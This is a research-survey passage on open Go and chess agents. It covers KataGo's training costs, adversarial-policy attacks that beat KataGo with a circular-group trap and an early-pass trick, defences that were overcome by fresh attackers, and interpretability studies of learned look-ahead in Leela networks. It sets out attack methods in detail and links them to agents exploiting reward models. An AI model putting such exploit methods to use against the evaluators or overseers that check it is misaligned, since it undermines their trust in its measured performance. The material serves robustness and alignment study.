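Wu released the code, superhuman networks and training data from the 19-day run. A third major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, and KataGo's project page has the networks and data from all three. The project then opened its training to volunteers. Lantz's *Go Lives* includes an account of why Go players donate their computing power. KataGo estimates the score in points, as people do, which makes it more useful for study than a program that estimates only the chance of winning.

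By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had taken more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train, about 29 times as much as the run that passed ELF OpenGo. KataGo's efficient method had already reached superhuman play with little compute, and the additional training was meant to make it stronger.

KataGo is still the standard open Go program in 2026. Its largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, and a recent release added support for transformers. It is well ahead of human players, but in 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the professionals who had lost to ELF OpenGo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. It is also easy to run, and AkitaOnRails' *Frank GO* (2026) shows a developer using it free on a home computer.

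### A rebuild for a few thousand dollars

Eric Jang's 2026 program, AutoGo, suggests that the cost has fallen further. Jang received about $10,000 of donated computing, and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel put the early experiments at about $4,000 and the final training run at about $3,000. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did much of the engineering, writing code and running experiments while Jang gave feedback. Jang found it good at tuning the program and carrying out experiments described to it, but poor at choosing the next experiment.

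Jang reports in *AutoGo* that the program won 80 of 104 games (77%) against a recent KataGo network on the full 19-by-19 board. Visitors to the AutoGo website can play against the program on that board or on a 9-by-9 one.

However, AutoGo relied heavily on KataGo. Jang trained the published version by best-response training, which rewards the learner for beating a fixed opponent. AlphaStar's exploiters learned in a similar way. AutoGo may have found weaknesses peculiar to KataGo, so its win rate does not show that it is the better player overall. Games against an unrelated strong program would be a fairer test. In May 2026, Jang was still checking whether AutoGo could reach a high level by self-play from random weights, as AlphaZero had.

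A few thousand dollars is therefore the price of catching up with an existing agent. Jang also notes that the first team to do something usually needs far more computing than those who follow. With KataGo to learn from, AutoGo needed few of KataGo's own techniques, and varying the search effort made little difference. Jang did find it helpful to start on a 9-by-9 board, where games are short and the network quickly learns to judge finished positions.

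### Using an agent and retraining one

Once the weights were public, researchers could attack KataGo or examine its activations without paying for any of its training.

Testing a different objective costs far more. To find out what happens if an agent earns points for capturing stones as well as for winning, a researcher has to train it on that reward. At an assumed price of $2 per V100 per hour, the main runs would cost roughly the following:

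| Training run | V100 GPU-days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo's final model | 27,000 | $1.3 million |
| KataGo's 19-day run | 513 | $25,000 |
| KataGo's networks in 2022 | over 15,000 | over $720,000 |

One training run is rarely enough, because two agents can differ by chance, as AlphaZero's copies did in their chess openings. Comparing two rewards with three runs each would cost about $150,000 at the price of KataGo's 19-day run. That is a large sum for an academic group, but far less than the roughly $7.8 million that six runs would cost at ELF OpenGo's price.

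A researcher who doesn't need a superhuman player can spend much less. Wu's two-day test runs reached about the level of a human professional. If each used as many GPUs as the main run, it took about 54 GPU-days and cost about $2,600, so six would cost about $16,000. Wu also reports that people had used the code to reach strong amateur level within days on a single GPU, which would cost a few hundred dollars. By 2019, cost was no longer a good reason to avoid small experiments on how a reward shapes a Go agent.

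Starting from KataGo's weights would reduce the cost further, but the new agent would inherit habits that KataGo learned under the ordinary reward. That would suit a test of whether further training can remove a habit. A test of what an agent learns from a different reward alone has to start from random weights, and Jang's shortcut of training against KataGo would also interfere with that test.

Some changes to the objective need no retraining. KataGo played its training games with different board sizes and values of komi, the points White receives for moving second, and its network takes both as inputs. A researcher can raise komi and see whether Black takes greater risks to make up the difference.

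Few of these savings apply directly to OpenAI Five. Several of KataGo's improvements change the tree search or the data it produces, and OpenAI Five did not use tree search. Simulating Go also takes very little computation, whereas running Dota 2 was a large part of OpenAI's costs. Cheaper training for Go therefore did not make it possible for academics to afford a rerun of OpenAI Five.

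## Attacks on KataGo as a test of robustness

In 2020 DeepMind's researchers beat a private replica of AlphaZero by training an opponent solely to beat it. KataGo's public weights let outsiders try the same approach on a program far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Starting in 2022, a team from MIT, UC Berkeley, FAR AI and McGill University trained an attacker that beats KataGo in almost every game but loses to amateurs.

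### The method's origin in simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced the method on simulated robots. It attacked humanoid figures that had learned simple sports by self-play and whose weights OpenAI had released. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. A blocker trained only to beat this particular runner won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

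To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against ordinary blockers but beat the contorted one in 99% of games, so the attack depended on the runner seeing the blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, which shows that strange behavior alone was not enough. Training the attacker took less than 3% as many steps of play as training its victim, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

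Training the runner against its attacker, the obvious remedy, cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had, by lying down and tripping the runner.

These robots were clumsy, so their weaknesses might simply have come from a lack of skill. KataGo offered a way to test that explanation.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

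In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker query access to KataGo's network but not its weights. The attacker had its own small network, which started from random weights and learned from games and tree search, much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since imitating KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.

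The search also had to change. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent picks moves the way the searching program would, so it discards any trap that it would avoid itself. As in DeepMind's attack on the replica, the attacker's search instead draws its opponent's replies from the opponent's own network. Suppose a trap gives the attacker a 90% chance of winning if KataGo plays elsewhere and 5% if KataGo defends. If KataGo's network gives playing elsewhere a probability of 80%, the trap is worth

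0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

An ordinary search based on a good defence would value the position near 0.05. The method models KataGo as playing straight from its network, without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's search at each point where KataGo is to move, which predicts its replies better but takes far more computation.

An attacker that loses every game learns little from the results, so the team first trained it against an early version of KataGo and moved on to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. For the more successful of its two attacks, the team then raised KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move. KataGo's auxiliary targets also helped, because they let the attacker learn something even from a lost game.

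### Passing too early

Like the attack on the AlphaZero replica, the team's first attack exploited the way computers score a finished game. Under the rules KataGo trained on, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo, far ahead by human standards, passed without removing them. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and KataGo lost most of its territory because of the stray stones.

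This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, with KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. At the $2 per V100-hour assumed earlier for KataGo's training, that is about $980. After KataGo's last move before the pass that lost it the game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points. An older KataGo network, also playing without search, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

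Some readers objected that KataGo was only following human convention, since the stray stones would have counted as dead in a human game. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, so it lost under the rules it had trained on and was configured to use. That answers the objection, but the attack has little practical importance, because its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with only eight visits per move.

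The team then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost every game against this version. The ban created a new weakness, because in some positions any move loses stones and passing is correct. Another attacker learned to set up such positions. Repeating the original training against the patched KataGo produced a much more serious attack.

### The circular group

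Stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group.

The second attack begins with a small group of the attacker's stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could escape, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the ring was safe until move 189, and people who had played for only a few months might have found a move to save it.

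KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. It often collapsed just one move before the capture. Giving KataGo more search helped less than one might expect:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are for KataGo without the ban on passing. With the ban, the attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one KataGo move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits.

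More search makes KataGo less vulnerable. The team's expert picked ten positions from KataGo's games against an earlier version of the attacker. Each was the last position in which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had played a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of them. After further training, the attacker set up threats that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. In sampled wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the deciding mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against weaker search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games played at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

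#### The price of the attack

Training the attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or about $107,000 at the same assumed price. Wang and colleagues estimated this at just under 14% of KataGo's training computation. Later work by some of the same researchers raised the estimate of KataGo's computation, which lowers the share to about 10%. Much of the spending went toward the last few percentage points of win rate, since a version trained for 1,206 GPU-days, or about $58,000, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

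The attack needed roughly a million training games, which is a lot for a university group but far fewer than KataGo's 57 million. An attacker that needed as much training as KataGo might have won simply by being a better player.

### Amateurs, experts and other Go programs

The attacker is a very poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. In more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So an amateur can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally. Rating systems that place every player on a single scale cannot represent this cycle.

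People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo bot available on KGS, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's closed program FineArt.

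The attacker trained against KataGo transferred to other Go programs less well than the idea behind it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. These win rates are low, but even the best professionals almost never beat these programs.

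The transfer suggests that the weakness is common to programs trained like AlphaZero. The three programs are not fully independent cases, though, because Leela Zero trained partly on ELF OpenGo's games.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the circular attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against new versions that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against a version from May 2023.

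Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and tried two others. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defending against attacks because the programs are extremely strong, an opponent can only make legal moves, and making a program more robust need not make it worse at the game. They also knew in advance which attack to prepare for.

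| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

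#### Training on known attacks

The gift attack exploited a new kind of mistake. KataGo offers the attacker two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker won none of 200 games, and the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, which cost about $14,000. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

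#### Rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved copy, and repeated this for nine rounds. About 18% of the defender's games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. With a little search, the defender could usually beat every attacker it had already trained against, but it still lost to the next one.

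These attacks differed mostly in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who understood one would understand them all, so KataGo seems to have learned particular rings without learning the general idea.

The attackers also took far more compute to train than the defenders: 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282. Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding the next one.

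To check whether the result depended on this sequence of opponents, the team trained a separate attacker from an early version that had not yet discovered the ring. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence seems to have partly worked, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. If that attacker's training had ended early, KataGo would have seemed robust.

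#### A different network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from anywhere on the board. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an attacker trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program was trained from scratch on its own games, so it could not have inherited the flaw from KataGo or ELF OpenGo.

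KataGo's training history also suggests that greater skill does not necessarily bring robustness. The weakness appeared early in training, and KataGo became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger.

### Possible causes of the blind spot

Wu suggested that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate a doomed ring as very safe.

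Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that had the same best move and almost the same score but differed by a stone or two, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. In layer 26, a few of the 256 channels (maps of the board that the layer computes) changed sharply when the ring was broken. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. This shows where the error becomes visible, but it may begin in an earlier layer. The team did not test whether altering these channels would improve KataGo's judgement.

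The transformer's failure led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play was the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that self-play may not be the only cause. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. On positions from 24 of the attacker's games, the convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70%, compared with 24% for a mixed network with transformer layers between the convolutional ones.

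Self-play therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Rings of this kind are rare in both human games and self-play, so a lack of examples could account for both results. The mixed design clearly helped, but Ju and colleagues tested it on games played against KataGo. The defences above also did well against old attacks, so the mixed network still needs to be tested with a new attacker trained against it.

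Such tests would be easier if finding failures took fewer resources. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that make trained agents fail, without training an attacker. It remains unclear whether an opponent could bring about those situations in a real game.

### Disputes over what the attacks show

#### Whether weakness at low search matters

Nobody uses KataGo without search for serious play, and without search it is only about as strong as a weak professional. A flaw that appears only in that setting is weak evidence about superhuman systems. This is a fair criticism of the passing trick and of some later attacks, such as the gift attack, which becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits. The criticism does not apply to the original ring attack, which won most of its games at 10 million visits. The May 2024 version of KataGo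 also lost most of its games at 65,536 visits, despite more than a year of training on such positions.

#### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Another objection is that if a strong human can learn to beat a program almost every time, perhaps it was never superhuman. Tseng and colleagues cite a LessWrong post with this view in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is rated more than 600 points above the top human. But that estimate assumes that results against some opponents predict results against others, and this assumption fails when opponents use these attacks.

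Much of this disagreement is about the word "superhuman". It is well established that KataGo is superhuman on average and worse than an amateur in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an all-knowing observer could pick moments at which an ordinary skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better than the program. KataGo fails because almost any amateur would save the ring. This standard is more useful for safety, since an overseer who knows only a system's average score could badly overestimate the system.

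#### Whether a blind spot resembles a wrong goal

A more important objection for alignment is that KataGo was playing to win but misjudged the position. This seems right, because its estimated chance of winning typically stayed near 100% until shortly before the capture, which suggests an error in evaluation rather than a misplaced goal. The attacks are therefore not examples of goal misgeneralization, and fixing the vulnerability would not show how to give a system the right goal.

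The attacks on KataGo bear on alignment methods that use one network to evaluate another, such as the reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained on human preferences. An agent that learns from this model is in much the same position as KataGo's attacker, because it gains by finding the model's errors, as the agent that played extremely long Pong rallies did. The Go results suggest that making the evaluating network more capable, or correcting each error as it turns up, may not be enough when the agent keeps learning.

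It is unclear how far the lesson extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and in chess DeepMind's attack worked only against an early version of its AlphaZero replica. The problem is not limited to Go, since the robots had it too, but they were far from superhuman.

### What the experiments required

Pelrine and the people who beat FineArt needed only to play against the programs they beat. But Pelrine had learned his method from an attacking program that trained against KataGo, which is open. Someone could study KataGo in private and then use the result against a closed system if that system accepts games from strangers, which AlphaZero never did.

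In principle, training the attacker required only queries to KataGo, but it took a million games, with a call to KataGo's network at nearly every step of the attacker's search. The researchers had the weights on their own machines, so they could make as many calls as they could pay for. DeepMind could have offered the same access to AlphaZero without revealing its weights, but did not.

The curriculum depended on the published early versions of KataGo. Without them, the attacker would have faced KataGo at full strength from its first game and might never have won. This may have happened in DeepMind's chess attack.

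Other steps required access to the weights or code, so nobody outside DeepMind could have carried them out on AlphaZero. The researchers changed KataGo's program to add the ban on passing, read its activations to locate the error, and continued its training to test the nine-round defence.

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their results with the earlier attack on DeepMind's replica, but they could only estimate the replica's strength. The program was private and had never played KataGo or a human, so they inferred its strength from its published results against other programs. Their estimates ranged from roughly the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human.

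## Look-ahead inside Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

In 2019, alignment researchers argued about whether AlphaZero's network would do any searching of its own without the tree search, but nobody in that exchange had measurements. Outsiders could take measurements on Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero, whose weights are public. From 2023 on, several small teams examined these networks for signs that they represent future moves and use them to choose the current one.

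### Probing and patching

Probes found human chess concepts in AlphaZero but could not show whether the network used them. Activation patching tests this by replacing one internal activation with the activation from a slightly altered chess position and checking whether the output changes.

In one chess puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate along the edge of the board. For patching, the experimenter also needs a version of the position in which the knight move is bad. Here, that version differs only by an extra pawn on h6, where it could block the rook along that edge.

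The experimenter runs the network on both versions and stores the activations. The experimenter then reruns the network on the original puzzle, but in one layer replaces the activations for one square with those from the altered version. The remaining layers run as usual. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the original activations carried information that the network needed.

In the early layers of Leela Chess Zero's network, the sensitive square is h6, the only place where the inputs differ. In the last layers it is g6, because the network computes a move's probability from the piece's starting and landing squares. In the middle layers, h4 also becomes important, although the rook will not land there until White's next turn.

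### How Leela Zero judges ladders

Ladders are a natural test of look-ahead in Go. They are diagonal capturing chases, which ELF OpenGo never fully mastered. The attacker captures the chased stones if the chase reaches the edge of the board, but the defender escapes if one of their other stones already lies in the path. Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker, and they find it by following the chase in their heads.

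Interpretability researchers studied ladders in Leela Zero's largest network in 2023. They built 50 pairs of positions, one with a breaker and one without. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. The researchers then ran the positions without a breaker and patched in activations from their partners. They scored each patch by how much of the gap it closed:

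effect = (log p after patching − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker)

Each layer has 256 channels, and channel 118 alone carried most of the judgement. Patching it in the first five layers changed only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers but closed 79.9% of the gap, which corresponds to a fall from 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel closed 15.7%. The judgement also forms about as early as the design permits, since information can travel only two board points per layer.

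The channel does not seem to simulate the chase. When the researchers moved one stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. The channel may simply register a stone along a diagonal, which later layers use when there is a ladder to judge. This rule of thumb would replace look-ahead in simple cases, and it would fit the network's much poorer judgement of ladders that started shorter or longer than the two lengths in the test. How the early layers compute the channel is still unclear. The researchers found 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together these accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

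Other channels were easier to read. One held something close to the network's final move preferences, and some kept track of each player's stones. The network also used the top edge of its internal board to store information about whether to pass. From how it did this, the researchers predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in one position than in three rotated copies of it, although the four are equivalent in Go. It was two to three times as likely. Few interpretability results come with a successful prediction about behaviour, and this one exposed an error that people would be unlikely to look for without studying the network's internals.

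### Three tests on Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) was the most thorough early study of look-ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They removed the tree search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. A similar, slightly smaller network has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search, far above most amateurs but below the best humans.

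The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The 24 attention heads in each layer move information between squares. This layout made it possible to test whether the square of a future move mattered.

#### Choosing the puzzles

Good players make most moves without calculating far ahead, so the team wanted positions in which rules of thumb fail. It started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and ran a tiny network with 390,000 weights on them. It kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less and Leela's network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one likely continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

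The tiny network also helped choose the altered positions. The team tried many small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, and picked one that ruined the best move according to Leela's network but barely affected the tiny network's choice. This focused the patching on what the stronger network could do and the weaker one could not.

In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the solver's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The share in the original collection was 47%. The results therefore come mostly from an unusual kind of position, and most of the effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

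#### Patching the square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second. They measure damage as the drop in the log odds of the correct first move, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).

Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. A square that will matter two turns later is therefore far more important than almost any other part of the board.

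#### Cutting the flow of information

When the team patched the attention heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 stood out. For every position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers that set how much information flows from each square to every square. In this head, the number for the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's was often large, and it was the largest of all 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles.

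The team set only that number to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million such numbers.

Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. The team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could be computing what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, the team blocked the flow of information out of that square only in the heads for the piece that moved, leaving the third move itself represented. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the test puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or the flow from a random square, had little effect.

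#### Reading the future move

The team also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, using the activations for the first move's landing square and for each candidate square. It was right 92% of the time on puzzles it had not trained on, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained network also passes on information about the position, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from what the trained network learned.

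The tests make up for each other's weaknesses. The probe directly tests for information about future moves but cannot show that the network uses it. Patching and cutting show that the network uses the information they disrupt, but connecting that information to future moves takes some interpretation. Like the probe, OpenAI's decoders for OpenAI Five's hidden state showed only that information about the future was present, not that the network used it.

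In the conference version, Jenner and colleagues found that their results also held for the network's estimate of who will win. All the experiments took about a day on one fast graphics processor. These rent for a few dollars an hour, so running the experiments would cost less than $100.

#### Gaps in the evidence

The effects are large on average but uneven. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed no effect even after the filtering, and readers might reasonably be sceptical of explanations for these exceptions. The landing square of the opponent's reply was also not especially important, which is odd for a system that calculates a line move by move. The team suggests the reply may have been too obvious to need much computation.

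No one knows what procedure produces these effects, either. The network might start from a promising checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might start from each possible first move and work out what could follow. An obvious further test is to change the activations so that the network plans a different third move and chooses its first move to suit. Jenner said the team had no such result. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often disrupted play, but random changes disrupted it about as much.

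### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using one consumer graphics card for two days. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

Probes became less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only slightly better than probes of an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's square also had a small effect. Seven moves ahead is therefore the limit of what these methods can detect, and the evidence for the third and fifth moves is much stronger.

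The same attention head in layer 12 does similar work at different distances. In some puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square to the third's or the first's. Whether it does so depends on the pattern of squares. It responds strongly when the opponent has just captured on the square where the solver last moved and the solver then plays elsewhere, but hardly responds when the solver moves to the square the opponent has just reached. These patterns have similar effects early and late in a line. This reuse of the head suggests that the network did not memorise a separate trick for each length of combination.

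Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. This required puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves, each with a clear and separate continuation. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the landing square of the alternative first move made the main move more likely, as expected. Patching the square of the alternative's follow-up move often did the same, which suggests that the network takes both lines into account when choosing a move.

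The effects were modest, and each group of puzzles that Cruz plots contains only 36 to 111 examples. Jenner had informally tried something similar on a few positions with two routes to checkmate, but never turned it into a systematic experiment. In those positions, the network's estimated chance of winning stayed high when Jenner disrupted either route alone and fell when Jenner disrupted both.

### A missed checkmate, traced to one pawn

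Patching shows which parts of a network are important, but not what they compute. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole computation in BT4, a newer Leela Chess Zero network. They trained simplified replacements for its layers, in which only a few features are active at a time. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". The team then weakened or strengthened individual features to see which ones affected a move.

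The main example is a position in which White's queen can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's rook does not defend h7. The network represented both facts. Strongly suppressing three features that carry the bishop's influence to h7 cut the probability of the mate to 0.7%. Copying the "rook covers this square" feature to h7, as if Black defended it, cut the probability to 9.3%.

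The hesitation came from somewhere else, White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on a mate in one:

| Condition | Queen takes h7, mate | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pawn on g2 removed | 91.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Feature for the g2 pawn switched off | 90.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues think the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence. Their explanation covers only one position and depends on how well the stand-ins match the original layers, but the agreement between the last two rows supports it.

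The team also compared the features behind the network's top two moves across many positions. It took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the figure was 1.63%. The network thus seems to work out candidate moves largely separately and in parallel. A search might look like this in a network that gets only one pass, but unrelated rules of thumb, each supporting its own move, would also produce little overlap. In another example, Lin and colleagues recovered the kind of look-ahead that Jenner's team had reported, with more of the steps visible.

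### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Jenner used only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network's failures. They used the logit lens, as the Leela Zero researchers had, feeding each layer's activations straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. This shows what the network would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

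In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture.

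The team repeated the earlier tests and found that look-ahead was still at work in these positions. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. A probe could predict that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, zeroing the single number in the layer-12 head cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So look-ahead had supported the correct move, but something else outweighed it.

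The team suspected a learned preference for safe play, meaning moves that guard one's own king and limit the opponent's threats. Late layers favoured such moves more strongly than earlier ones did. To test whether this caused the failures, the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

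With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The adjustment must therefore do more than uncover answers the network had already found. Some of the recovered puzzles may have been solved because it favors aggressive moves in general. Such a preference would help in puzzles, where the answer is often a sacrifice, but it could make the network worse in ordinary games.

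The most useful part of the study for alignment checks whether the training objective explains the network's choice of quiet moves. Leela's network learns to match the visits of a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search with the original training settings and found that it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the objective would have favored that move. The network had carried over a preference that served it well in ordinary training games to positions where it does harm.

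This resembles goal misgeneralization more than KataGo's blind spot does, because here the network had computed the better move and still chose another. It is not a clear case, because nobody has shown that the network pursues safety as a goal. A tendency to rate risky moves lower would be enough to explain its choices. Either way, an overseer who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determined the network's choices would have mispredicted thousands of these moves.

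### Could it all be pattern recognition?

The network may have learned to recognise combinations without calculating them move by move. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Jenner's post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The knight sacrifice on g6 is a familiar trick, which the reader would play at once in a fast game. To recognise when it works, a network has to check that the rook can reach h4 and that no black piece can block on h6. Damaging the activations for h4 would then spoil the choice even if the network never considered a future position. The reader concluded that the paper's methods could not, even in principle, distinguish this kind of pattern recognition from look-ahead.

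Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between pattern matching and planning. A pattern can cover one exact arrangement of pieces, any rook mate on the same edge of the board, or any rook mate at all, and a broad enough pattern starts to resemble a general method. Jenner placed Leela's network somewhere in the middle, pointing to attention heads that perform the same function across many kinds of position. Cruz's finding that one head handles several look-ahead distances strengthens that reply, although Cruz could not say whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

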